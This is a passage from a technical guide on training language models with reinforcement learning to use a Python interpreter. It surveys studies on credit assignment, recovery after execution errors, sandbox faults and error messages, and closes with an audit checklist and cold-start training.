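Discounting distinguishes between turns, but it doesn't necessarily protect good calls in wrong attempts from blame. In the example with three correct attempts, the calls that led to right answers have a return of 0.9, the right answers have 1, and all four turns of the wrong attempt have 0. The advantages are +0.71 for the successful calls and −1.22 for every turn in the wrong attempt. Total tool credit is then −159, slightly worse than the −147 without discounting, because calls come before answers and discounting reduces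 their credit.

GTPO addresses this by giving wrong attempts a partial reward of up to 0.5, based on how similar their code is to the code in correct attempts. A wrong attempt with sensible code therefore scores higher than one with hopeless code. When a group contains only one wrong attempt, though, the partial reward has little effect. Without discounting it would have none, just as scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 has none.

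Ding and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a cold start on 1,200 examples and then trained it for 40 steps. GTPO averaged 51.3% on five mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 49.8%, though GRPO did better on one of the five. GTPO's code ratio rose to nearly 98%, while GRPO's levelled off around 85%. A larger share of GTPO's calls also ran without an error (79.8% against 76.8%).

Shorter runs of 30 steps, tested on two benchmarks, show where the gain came from:

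| Version | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 43.9% |
| With a reward for each turn | 46.2% |
| With discounting as well | 45.3% |
| With partial rewards as well | 46.9% |

Most of the improvement came with the first change. Discounting lowered the score, but adding partial rewards made up for the loss. The first change also included a penalty of 0.1 if the first turn contained no tool call. That penalty alone could explain the higher code ratio, so these results don't show that finer credit keeps models using their tools. GRPO's code ratio was also already 85%, so there was no abandonment to prevent in this setting.

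## What the model does next after an error

When a call fails, the model reads an error message and chooses how to continue. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists the options: repeat the call, change its arguments, call something else, or answer in text. With a code interpreter, these become rerunning the program, repairing it, writing a different one, or finishing without code. In the choice model, this decision determines r, the accuracy after a failure.

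Running the same program again is usually pointless, because Python will fail in the same way. But in one test case in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), a service rejects a call because of a rate limit, and the right response is to repeat it. An overloaded sandbox could cause similar failures in a code interpreter. *Agent-Diff* (2026) divides recovery much more finely, into 14 strategies that include looking up a correct value, going back for missing information and checking prerequisites.

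### Four measures of recovery

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, studied recovery on 259 science tasks in an environment with 1,780 tools. They define four measures:

- Adaptation = P(the next action differs from the failed one | a call failed)
- Tuning = P(the next call succeeds | a call failed, and the model changed the call but kept the tool)
- Switching = P(the next call succeeds | a call failed, and the model changed the tool)
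- Loop escape = 1 − P(the next action is identical and fails again | a call failed)

A code interpreter is a single tool, so tuning and switching need new definitions. A trainer could count editing the failed program as tuning and writing a program that uses another method as switching.

Suppose a trainer examines 40 failed calls at each of two points in training. The numbers are invented.

| What the model did next | Step 0 | Of these, ran | Step 100 | Of these, ran |
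| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the same program | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Repaired the program | 15 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrote a different program | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Answered in text | 10 | – | 30 | – |

Between step 0 and step 100, adaptation rises from 75% (30/40) to 95%, tuning from 40% (6/15) to 50%, switching from 60% (3/5) to 75%, and loop escape from 77.5% (1 − 9/40) to 95%.

All four measures have improved, but the model now makes another call after only 25% of errors, down from 75%. The share of errors followed directly by a working call has also fallen, from 25% to 12.5%. The adaptation measure here counts a text answer as a changed action, but it would still rise from 67% to 80% if text answers were left out. Trainers should therefore report the rate of another call after an error alongside these measures.

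Adaptation and loop escape are also nearly the same measure. They differ only when an identical call succeeds the second time.

Shen and colleagues analysed 6,617 errors made by models ranging from small open ones to GPT-5. The median model had an adaptation rate of 32.9%, meaning it repeated the failed call unchanged about two times out of three. Median tuning was 6.6%, switching 15.3% and loop escape 35.7%. At that tuning rate, a model that kept changing its call would need about ten tries for a 50% chance of success, even if every try were independent, and few training runs allow that many calls.

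They also measured how often a correct action immediately followed a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, this rate was 40% at steps 2–3, rose to 57% at steps 6–7, fell to 9% at steps 8–9 and rose again to 63% at steps 10–12. Some of these swings may be noise. Qwen3-VL-8B started at 29%, fell to 10% and stayed low. It averaged 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4% of tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%.

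### Why small models repeat failed calls

Developers generally assume that an error message makes a model less likely to repeat the failed call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The tasks came from a simulated office, with tools for files, contacts and calendars. He took a correct call, introduced a mistake such as a missing argument, and measured the model's probability of writing the faulty call before and after it appeared in the context with its error message:

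corrective gain = log probability before the failure − log probability after it

A positive gain means that a failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. The average gain was −17.38 nats, so the failed call became much more likely. The change was about one nat per token of the call. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. For every model, the failed call became more likely in at least 90% of the test cases.

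When the models chose among four candidate calls, their average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. The three SmolLM2 models account for nearly all of this increase, with rates of 43%, 41% and 27%, while the other three had rates of 3%, 0% and 0%. The 0% rate before the failure is unsurprising, because Gumaan generated the mistakes by fixed rules and didn't collect them from the models.

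The model might repeat a call because it copies text from its context or because it misunderstands the error. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The change in the log probability of a repeated call with this reply measures copying, and the further change with the error message measures the effect of reading it. For the largest model, copying added 11.67 nats and the error message added another 2.24.

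Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the increase. The message slightly raised the probability when it should have reduced it, perhaps because the message named the tool and the argument again.

In a second experiment, Gumaan made single edits to correct Python programs so that they failed their tests, then showed the three smallest models the interpreter's real tracebacks. This time the message pushed the models away from the failed program, but only slightly. For one 360-million-parameter model, the message lowered the failed program's log probability by 0.67 nats, while copying raised it by 71.02. The totals are larger than for the office calls because programs are much longer. Per token, the net effect was again about one nat.

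A traceback often quotes the line that failed, which gives the model another copy of the faulty code. In the office tasks, quoting the failed call in the error message made the model more likely to repeat it, by a further 0.71 nats, while adding a hint about the correct argument made no measurable difference.

Copying isn't always harmful, since a repaired program usually keeps most of the original text. In the office tasks, the log-probability of the correct call also rose by 4.30 nats after the failure, but that of the failed call rose about four times as much.

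Larger models may be less prone to this. Within each model family, the larger model showed a weaker effect, and a line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time shifts that point to between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against using it as a forecast.

Much stronger models sometimes repeat calls too, whatever the cause. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering sets when it planned one step at a time. When it planned all its calls in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

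### Less repetition doesn't mean more solved problems

Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks on its own, using greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. He compared several ways of handling a failed call:

| Treatment of the failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
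| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Delete the call and the error message | 80% | 33% |
| Keep both, but block the model from writing the same call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure made repetition much worse because greedy decoding always gives the same output in the same context. Reinforcement learning samples tokens at random, so deletion would probably do less harm there.

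Blocking the exact call nearly eliminated repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one attempt, the model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The success rate was higher only with the instruction not to repeat calls, and it isn't clear why, since the instruction's effect on repetition could have been due to chance. The gain from 42% to 58% was also only four more tasks out of 24.

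Replacing the failed call with a description is probably a poor choice for a code interpreter. A model that can no longer see its 30-line program would have to rewrite all of it to add one missing import.

### When failed code helps and working code misleads

Bai and colleagues conclude that a crash can help by forcing a revision, and that flawed code that runs can mislead. They base this on 960 attempts by their trained model at AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Of the 345 correct attempts, 39.4% contained at least one program that failed. Of the 615 wrong ones, 36.0% contained only programs that ran.

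Their percentages also allow a more informative comparison, with approximate counts:

| Code in the attempt | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every program ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| A program failed, but the last one ran | 17 | 26 | 40% |
| The last program failed | 119 | 368 | 24% |

Attempts in which every program ran were about twice as accurate as attempts with an error (49% against 26%). The model rarely revised its code successfully after an error. The last program ran in only 43 of the 530 attempts with an error. In most of the correct attempts with an error, the last program failed, so the model must have reached its answer in text or from an earlier program's output. Outcome reward also reinforces these correct attempts, which could teach the model to finish in text after an error.

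These figures don't rule out a benefit from crashes, because hard problems probably cause both more errors and more wrong answers. A fairer test would give two copies of the model the same flawed program, then show one copy the program's wrong result and the other an error message. Bai and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

Their training curves show that execution success can fall while the model improves. The success rate rose for about 100 steps and then declined, especially as they raised the limit on calls from two to three and then four. Accuracy kept improving, and by the end nearly every attempt contained code. They suggest that the model was revising its code more often, which produced more failed calls. But in the 3-billion-parameter run from *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, accuracy fell along with execution success, so a trainer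 has to interpret execution success alongside accuracy.

### Correct results that the model ignores

Even when the code runs and returns the right answer, the model may not use it. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model has to find the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Since x² = 2y + 18, the squared distance is y² + 2y + 18 = (y + 1)² + 17, and its minimum is 17. The model had worked out 18 in text, and it still answered 18 after its code returned 17.

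Xu and colleagues used a language model to review more than 32,000 attempts by models trained to use a code interpreter. In 40–60% of the wrong attempts, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. They then examined wrong answers from four models on four problem sets. For every combination of model and problem set, the model had ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of its wrong answers. These figures are estimates, because the reviewing model could misjudge an attempt.

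In the choice model, a is the accuracy when code runs. Ignoring correct results lowers a, so fixing execution errors may not be enough to make using code competitive with solving the problem without it.

The researchers' remedy, ATTC, works without further training. It uses the model's confidence in its code to decide how the model should treat the result. For each token in the code, ATTC takes the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at that position, then computes the geometric mean:

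confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the confidence is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that expresses trust in the result. Otherwise, it inserts one suggesting that the model improve the code or reconsider its approach.

ATTC raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool model gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. The four 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10 to 17 points on Minerva but usually by only one to four points on the other tests. It is unknown whether using ATTC during training would also keep a model from abandoning its interpreter.

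### Training on the model's own errors

Standard GRPO gives a model some practice at recovery, but it penalizes good repairs in attempts that end in a wrong answer, and it teaches nothing when every attempt in a group fails. Deleting all attempts with execution errors from the training data would remove even this practice.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn failed attempts into new starting points. Their method, Fission-GRPO, has three stages:

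1. The model makes several attempts at a task, and training updates it with ordinary GRPO.
2. The software selects the attempts with a malformed or incorrect call and adds an error message to each. The new prompt then contains the original task, the failed call and the message.
3. The model makes a new group of attempts from each such prompt. GRPO compares these attempts with each other and updates the model again.

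In the third stage, the failed call is part of the prompt, so its tokens get no advantage and all attempts in the group start from the same error. The attempts are therefore compared only on how the model responds to that error. An attempt that merely copies the failed call should score poorly, so this training may also counteract the copying that Gumaan measured.

Starting from the error can also produce more useful groups. Suppose, with invented rates, that the model solves a task 2% of the time from the beginning but 20% of the time after seeing a helpful error message. With a right-or-wrong reward, 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures in the first case, compared with 83% in the second. This kind of difference is why Zhang and colleagues expect the second stage of practice to be more informative.

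The software writes a fixed error message for malformed calls, while a 32-billion-parameter simulator model writes the message for calls that are well-formed but incorrect. The simulator is given both the failed call and the correct one, but is trained to avoid revealing the answer. Two human reviewers judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages did not reveal it. The software uses the most recent failures first, since the model being trained may no longer make its older mistakes.

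Zhang and colleagues tested Fission-GRPO on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark that allows up to 20 retries after an error. They define the recovery rate as the share of tasks with at least one error that the model still completes. Fission-GRPO raised this rate for Qwen3-8B by 5.7 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO. The success rate on tasks without an error rose by only 1.75 points, so most of the benefit came from better recovery. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%.

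The wording of the error messages mattered. When every error produced the same generic message, accuracy was 44.00%, so practice with uninformative errors provided less than a third of the four-point gain. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because Fission-GRPO also outperformed GRPO when both had the same number of updates. It scored 46.75% to GRPO's 41.75% with 432 updates, and 46.12% to 43.75% with 312. The best competing method reached 44.88%, about two points below Fission-GRPO.

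In one file-management task, the untrained model kept making invalid calls until the conversation broke down. The GRPO model detected the error but then used a parameter that the tool didn't have. The Fission-GRPO model searched for the file, then tried again.

No one appears to have tested Fission-GRPO with a code interpreter. An interpreter already produces error messages for crashes, so a trainer could skip the simulator in those cases. Code that runs but gives a wrong result is harder, because Python produces no message about the mistake. The benchmark also requires tool calls, so the results don't show whether better recovery would stop a model from switching to text.

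### Reinforcement learning that made a model more persistent

Ordinary outcome-based training can also improve persistence. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, payments and music. The model operates the apps by writing Python in an interpreter that keeps its variables between calls. The reward was the share of automatic checks that an attempt passed, with no bonus for retrying.

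The researchers compared the model before and after training on tasks that they had kept out of the training set:

| Measurement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of giving up after a failed app call | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Execution errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Turns with several separate pieces of code (average frequency) | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Documentation look-ups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |

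On a separate test set, the share of completed tasks rose from 39.2% to 71.3%.

In one attempt before training, a search for the user's roommates failed because the model hadn't supplied an access token. The model concluded that it couldn't use the phone app and moved on to another part of the task. After training, it was more likely to look up the documentation, log in and try again.

"Giving up" here means dropping part of a task, not abandoning the interpreter. The size of the improvement also depends on what 0.23 and 0.076 measure. If they are shares of failed calls, the model became about a third as likely to give up after an error. If they are counts per turn or per attempt, the fall in errors could explain nearly all of the change, because errors fell by almost the same factor.

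The choice model suggests two reasons why training favoured persistence in this setting. First, a model can't send a payment or search a phone's contacts by reasoning in text, so it gets little reward if it gives up on the interpreter. Second, the reward includes partial credit, so repairing one failed step can increase the reward even if the model doesn't complete the whole task. On a mathematics problem, by contrast, a model can get the full reward by answering in text, and it gets nothing for a successful repair if its final answer is wrong.

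## Which execution errors occur and how to remove the avoidable ones

Some code fails because the idea behind it is wrong, and only a better model will avoid that. But code based on the right idea can also fail because the interpreter lacks a library, doesn't keep variables between runs, or returns nothing when the program never prints its result. A trainer can prevent many of these failures by changing the interpreter rather than the model or the reward.

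### One task, several failures

The Python line `print(1000 // 7)` answers how many multiples of 7 there are up to 1,000. The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so the line prints 142. The programs below also use sound methods, but none of them gives the model the answer.

This one uses a library without importing it:

```python
print(math.floor(1000 / 7))
```

The model gets back `NameError: name 'math' is not defined`. Adding `import math` would fix the error, and recent versions of Python include this suggestion in the error message.

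The next attempt spreads the work over two calls:

```python
# First call
limit = 1000

# Second call
print(limit // 7)
```

The first call runs. If the interpreter is stateless (each call starts afresh), the second returns `NameError: name 'limit' is not defined`. The missing import also caused a `NameError`, but this code would work in a notebook such as Jupyter, where variables persist.

Here the model forgot to indent the body of a loop:

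```python
count = 0
for n in range(7, 1001, 7):
count += 1
print(count)
```

The model receives `IndentationError: expected an indented block after 'for' statement on line 2`. Python checks the whole program's syntax before running any of it, so even the first line does not run.

The last program contains no mistake that Python can detect:

```python
len(range(7, 1001, 7))
```

The code computes 142 but discards the result. When it is run as a script, it returns empty output, and the run still counts as a success in the execution success rate.

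A missing package is easy to confuse with a missing import. If the model writes `import sympy` and gets `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'sympy'`, the code is fine but the library isn't installed. Editing the import won't fix this, so the trainer should install the package once, which fixes it for every future attempt.

Timeouts are more ambiguous because they can be caused by either the model's code or the sandbox. Endless loops and overly long searches can time out, but so can a quick program on an overloaded machine. Other sandbox failures, such as a crashed worker process or a lost connection, can make even `print(1000 // 7)` fail.

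### How often each failure occurs

The most detailed count comes from much stronger models than those in most studies of tool abandonment. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, gave 24 AI agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 48 tasks that involved building a financial model of a company. The agents could write files and run shell commands, and about two-thirds of the commands ran Python. Of their 23,186 calls, 2,009 (8.7%) failed:

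| What went wrong | Failed calls | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python crashed while running | 1,187 | 59% |
| Python rejected the program's syntax | 163 | 8% |
| A limit on output length cut off the call | 467 | 23% |
| The code tried to write outside its folder | 163 | 8% |
| The command or tool didn't exist | 23 | 1% |
| The tool software itself failed | 4 | 0.2% |
| The command timed out | 2 | 0.1% |

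Two rules of the test, the limit on output length and the ban on writing outside one folder, account for 31% of the failures. The actual number of crashes was somewhat higher than the number counted, because the archive kept only the first 300 characters of each result. In 144 runs with complete records, 84% of the tracebacks were still visible when the results were cut to that length.

NameErrors were the most common identified type among the 1,349 Python failures in the shortened records, with 291 cases (22%). There were also 175 TypeErrors (usually caused by using the wrong kind of value), 148 SyntaxErrors and 95 KeyErrors (caused by looking up an entry that doesn't exist). Lu and colleagues attribute the NameErrors mainly to long scripts that agents wrote in pieces, where one piece used a name that an earlier piece should have defined. They inferred this from how the agents worked and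 didn't count the causes. Some NameErrors came from missing imports. For example, one agent used a spreadsheet library's `Font` without importing it, then added the import on its next turn.

In *BankerToolBench* (2026), another test on financial work, KeyErrors and TypeErrors made up nearly half of the failed shell commands. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to their agents receiving all the company figures as text in the prompt, which left no external source where they could look up the wrong entry. The mix of errors therefore depends on the task, and anyone training a model on mathematics problems should count its errors separately.

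Error rates also vary greatly between models. They ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *BankerToolBench*, and from 2.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 20.2% for GPT-OSS-120B in the study by Lu and colleagues. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, about 31% of the 3-billion-parameter model's calls failed during the first 200 training steps.

The strong agents usually recovered, too. Of the 547 runs with a visible Python failure, 539 still produced a workbook, and an agent's error rate did not correlate significantly with its final score. These counts help identify which errors to look for, but they are weak evidence of how much errors harm a small model in training.

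### Keeping variables between calls

The most direct fix for the second program in the example is to keep the interpreter running throughout an attempt, so that later calls can use variables and functions from earlier ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CoRT* when they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, using an interpreter that works like a Jupyter notebook. They expected this to make the code more efficient and reduce errors.

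The price is that old values can cause mistakes without an error message. Suppose an earlier call has set `count = 0`, and the model then runs this:

```python
for n in range(7, 1001, 7):
    count += 1
print(cuont)
```

A stateful interpreter keeps variables after a crash, so rerunning corrected code can give a wrong result. For example, a model sets `count` to 0 in one call, then runs a second call in which a loop raises `count` to 142 and a misspelled last line crashes. The model corrects the spelling and reruns the second call, but `count` starts at 142, so the program prints 284. A stateless interpreter would have returned a NameError because `count` was defined in the earlier call, which is annoying but less dangerous than a plausible wrong number.

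Persistent state also requires a separate session for each attempt, which stays open until the attempt ends. With thousands of attempts per training step, this takes a lot of memory. The sessions must be isolated, because otherwise one attempt could read another's variables, which might include the answer. A trainer who can't provide such sessions should at least add a sentence to the prompt telling the model that each program has to be complete, though a small model may not follow it reliably.

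### Libraries and indentation

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an especially forgiving interpreter built for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The interpreter imports common libraries in advance, loads the image into a variable, keeps variables between calls and fixes small mistakes such as bad indentation. If the model tries to crop a region that extends slightly past the image's edge, the interpreter moves the coordinates inside the image.

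Importing libraries in advance is fairly safe, but the imported names have to match the ones the model uses. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, gave existing models an interpreter that had already loaded the algebra library SymPy under the short name `sp`. With only that import, code that calls `sympy.sqrt(2)` raises a NameError. They put the exact import lines in the prompt, which should prevent most such errors. They also warned the model that importing any other library would fail, since without that warning the ban would have caused avoidable errors.

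Loading large libraries can also slow every call if the interpreter restarts each time. Keeping a process ready with the libraries loaded avoids this delay but uses more memory.

Patching indentation is riskier because the intended program can be ambiguous. In the example with the unindented loop, indenting only the third line makes the program print 142. Indenting everything after the `for` line is also valid Python, but it prints every number from 1 to 142. Nothing in the text establishes which version was intended. A cautious patch would therefore fix only code with one sensible reading, such as a program in which every line has the same unnecessary indentation, and return an error for the rest.

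### Results that the program never prints

Notebooks display the value of a program's last line even without a `print`. The interpreter that Shang and colleagues used does the same, so `len(range(7, 1001, 7))` would return 142. However, `answer = len(range(7, 1001, 7))` would still display nothing, because Python doesn't display the value of an assignment. If the last value is a very long list, displaying it can fill the model's context, so the software should limit the length of the output.

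For the remaining cases, the interpreter can at least report that the code printed nothing. The system built by Zhang, Colas and colleagues tells the model that the code "has been executed but returned no output". This message adds only a few tokens and lets the model distinguish a missing `print` from a call that never ran.

But such a message has to be true. In one run described by Lu and colleagues, the agent Hunyuan hy3 began its commands with an instruction to stop a hung spreadsheet program. That instruction also matched the agent's own command and killed it before the real work started. The agent received "(ok, no output)" three times in a row. It blamed a library, then the way it had passed in the script, then the tool. It found the remaining errors in its workbook only as its turns ran out. If the tool had reported that the process had been killed, the agent would have had a much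 better clue.

### What an error message should contain

Python tracebacks are often long, and the sandbox used for TORL filled them with irrelevant file paths, so Li and colleagues kept only the last line, such as `NameError: name 'a' is not defined`. This saves context and avoids quoting the faulty code back to the model, which Gumaan found can make small models more likely to repeat it.

Returning only the last line of an error message leaves out the line number. One of the TORL examples returned `TypeError: 'int' object is not subscriptable`, meaning the code treated a whole number like a list. The model can probably find this mistake in a short program, but in a 60-line program with many indexed variables it may have to guess. A reasonable compromise is to return the last line plus the number of the line that failed in the model's own code, leaving out the sandbox's files. If the program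 printed a lot before it crashed, the software should cut the beginning of the output, because the error normally appears at the end. Lu and colleagues did this by returning the last 6,000 characters.

Suggestions in error messages are of limited help. Python sometimes guesses the intended name and adds "Did you mean" to the message. The agents in that study received 49 such suggestions and adopted 15 within two turns. Some of the others may have been wrong or led to a different repair.

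An error message about a cut-off call should explain the real cause. When the output limit truncated a shell command, the software told the agent that its reply had probably been too long and that it should write the script in smaller pieces. Of the 131 runs that received this message, 109 (83%) still produced a workbook. When the limit truncated a call to the file-writing tool, the software reported only that the call lacked a file path, which was misleading because the real problem was the reply's length. In one run, Doubao 2.1-pro responded by making the same overlong call six times in a row, which used up 89% of the run's output. The two situations also differ in other ways, so this isn't a fair test of the messages.

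The software should also respond to calls over the limit. In TORL, it ignores any further code after an attempt reaches the limit. Li, Tang and colleagues instead add a note telling the model to continue without Python. Adding a note seems better, since a model that gets no reply has no information about whether its code ran and may make up a result.

Some calls never reach the interpreter because the model omits the marker that triggers execution. Bai and colleagues avoid this by running every well-formed code block, but this rule may also run code that the model wrote only as an illustration. They adopted the rule along with several other changes, so their final model's accuracy doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

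### Should the interpreter correct the model's code?

Automatic repair is most attractive early in training, when it can raise execution success above the rate at which code does as well as text. Small models are also poor at repairing their own code, as the figures from Bai and colleagues showed, so preventing an error probably helps them more than explaining it well.

The model may come to depend on automatic repairs to its code. If the interpreter supplies every missing import, an attempt gets the same reward with or without `import math`, so training does not favour including it. The model's code could then fail in an ordinary interpreter.

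Some indirect evidence supports this concern. After training with an interpreter, the model from Bai and colleagues lost much of its accuracy when they stopped running its code. This shows that the model depended on execution, but not that it depended on a particular repair. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the agent MiniMax M3 made four calls to file-editing tools that didn't exist in the test, presumably because it had learned to use them elsewhere. But only eight of the study's 23,186 calls named a nonexistent tool, and the agents switched to the right one immediately. Strong models, at least, seem to adapt quickly to a new interface.

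According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) from the Chinese company Kuaishou, training in a clean sandbox with a fixed interface can lead a model to overfit to that interface and recover poorly from realistic failures. Kuaishou therefore varied the tool names, output formats and prompts when training its coding agent. It also introduced missing packages, temporary command failures, cut-off outputs and noisy logs, so that the model would learn to keep diagnosing problems instead of stopping at the first one. *AgentRobustBench* likewise found that a model trained with disturbances gave up less often.

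I would not deliberately add failures at the start of training for a small model. Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model performed clearly worse when 10% of its calls failed at random. A model whose code fails in a third of its calls already gets plenty of practice with errors. I would start with an interpreter that repairs some errors. Once most of the model's code runs, I would remove the repairs and perhaps add a few failures.

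A trainer can measure how much the model depends on repairs by running a sample of its programs twice, with and without them. Suppose that at the start of training, 60% run without repairs and 80% run with them. If 200 steps later these rates are 90% and 93%, the model has learned to write code that rarely needs repair. If they are 62% and 95%, nearly all of the improvement depends on the repairs. That may be acceptable if users will get the same interpreter, but otherwise the trainer should withdraw the repairs gradually and check that accuracy doesn't fall.

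Repairs may also not be enough. Hou and colleagues report that when they trained Qwen2.5-VL without a cold start, attempts with code were correct less often than direct answers, and the model quickly switched to text alone. They describe a single sandbox for all of the model's code, so this presumably happened even with the pre-imported libraries and patched indentation. Such repairs can let a program with a small error run, but they can't make the model choose a useful program or read the result correctly.

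### When the sandbox is at fault

A sandbox fault is particularly harmful because only attempts with code are exposed to it. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in all eight attempts of a GRPO group, four with code and four in text. The eight rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Now suppose an overloaded sandbox times out on two of the attempts with code, and both end with a wrong answer:

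| Attempts | Number | Advantage of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, correct | 4 | +0.58 |
| Code, correct | 2 | +0.58 |
| Code, wrong because of the sandbox | 2 | −1.73 |

The average advantage is now +0.58 for text and −0.58 for code, so a group that would otherwise have had no effect pushes the model towards text, even though the group's code was as good as its text reasoning.

When the sandbox causes the errors, trying a different reward or training algorithm would be a waste of time. It is better to rerun the failed call and, if that doesn't work, leave the attempt out of the update. But the software must distinguish sandbox faults from the model's own mistakes. If it leaves out every attempt that times out, it will also leave out those where the model wrote an endless loop, and the model will never learn to avoid such loops.

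Measuring processor time helps to distinguish endless loops from programs waiting for a free worker. An endless loop uses processor time constantly, whereas a waiting program uses almost none. A limit on processor time therefore stops the same programs whether the machine is busy or idle. The trainer still needs a second limit on total elapsed time, because a program can also hang while waiting for something that never arrives.

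Fewer correct programs fail with longer time limits, but training slows down. Training with tool calls is already slow. In the TORL runs, allowing one call per attempt doubled the average training step from 118 to 237 seconds, and allowing two raised it to 288. Zhang, Colas and colleagues allow 60 seconds of computation per turn and state the limit in the prompt, which also warns against endless loops and listing all permutations of a long list.

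Isolation is as important as speed. Li and colleagues first tried a very fast Python executor that wasn't isolated from the training software. Code that accessed memory illegally could have crashed the whole run, so they switched to a slightly slower but isolated sandbox. Shang and colleagues built a separate service for the same reason. It puts the calls in a central queue and sends them in batches of up to 64 to worker machines, each with 1,024 worker processes. The service handled up to 45,000 calls per training step and returned results in 0.3 seconds on average, so a well-designed sandbox needn't slow training down.

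A faulty environment can also appear to work. The Kuaishou developers found that a software project's environment can produce exit codes and logs that suggest success without ever running the intended tests. They accept an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gives the same results when run again. The equivalent check for a code interpreter is to run programs with known answers and compare the output with those answers.

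### An audit to do before changing the reward

The order of these checks matters, because a fault in an early one can distort the results of those that follow.

1. Send the example programs above through the same software that training uses, along with a correct program, an endless loop and a call that is too long. Read exactly what the model would receive, and correct any message that is missing, misleading or false.
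2. Run `print(1000 // 7)` several thousand times at the load that training will produce. Every copy should return 142 within the time limit. Find the cause of any that don't before going further.
3. Search the text-only attempts for Python that never ran. If there is much of it, fix the detection of code blocks, since the logged code ratio is too low.
4. Take about 200 failed calls from early training and sort them by error type. Divide the NameErrors into missing imports, variables from earlier calls and misspellings, because each needs a different repair. Count calls that ran but returned nothing as a separate group.
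5. Compare the prompt with the interpreter. It should state which libraries are available and under what names, whether variables persist, how long a program may run, how many calls the model can make and where it may write files.
6. Install missing packages, display the value of the last line and decide whether to keep variables between calls. None of these changes requires the software to guess what the model's code was supposed to do.
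7. Rerun the stored programs in the improved interpreter, keeping the calls of each attempt in their original order. If 500 of 1,000 calls failed before and 200 of those now run, execution success rises from 50% to 70%. In the earlier example, where code broke even at 60%, that would be enough to make code the better choice. The estimate is optimistic if the rescued programs give correct results less often than the others.
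8. If too many calls still fail, add automatic patches for the most common slips. Log the execution success rate with and without them from the first step.
9. Start two short training runs from the same checkpoint, one with the old interpreter and one with the new. If the code ratio falls equally fast in both, even though far fewer calls fail in the second, execution errors are probably not the main cause. The next things to examine are then the model's starting skills and the reward.

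## Teaching tool use before reinforcement learning

A cold start can teach a model to use a result well and to continue after an error, which a better interpreter can't do. In the choice model, a cold start can raise the execution success rate, the accuracy after working code and the accuracy after a failure before reinforcement learning begins. It also changes how often the model starts with code, and therefore how much practice it gets with the interpreter.

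In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on 107 kinds of reasoning and planning task and tested them on 37 other kinds. Their cold start used 6,500 attempts by GPT-4o, all with correct answers.

| Model | Untrained, text only | Untrained, with interpreter | After cold start | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 18.3% | 20.1% | 48.0% | 58.0% |
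| 7B | 32.2% | 38.1% | 57.0% | 66.6% |
| 14B | 44.1% | 44.4% | 60.1% | 72.4% |

Before training, using the interpreter raised the largest model's score by only 0.3 points. After the cold start, that model scored 16 points above its original text-only result. The cold-start examples also taught it to reason about this kind of puzzle, so the interpreter doesn't account for the whole gain. But the 7B model improved less when it learned from the same number of examples that used only text or only a single program.

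Reinforcement learning without the cold start brought little improvement, probably because the untrained models produced too few useful attempts. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) reports a similar problem with image and video tools, where a model that skipped the supervised stage struggled to produce coherent attempts early in training.

### Five ways to start the same model

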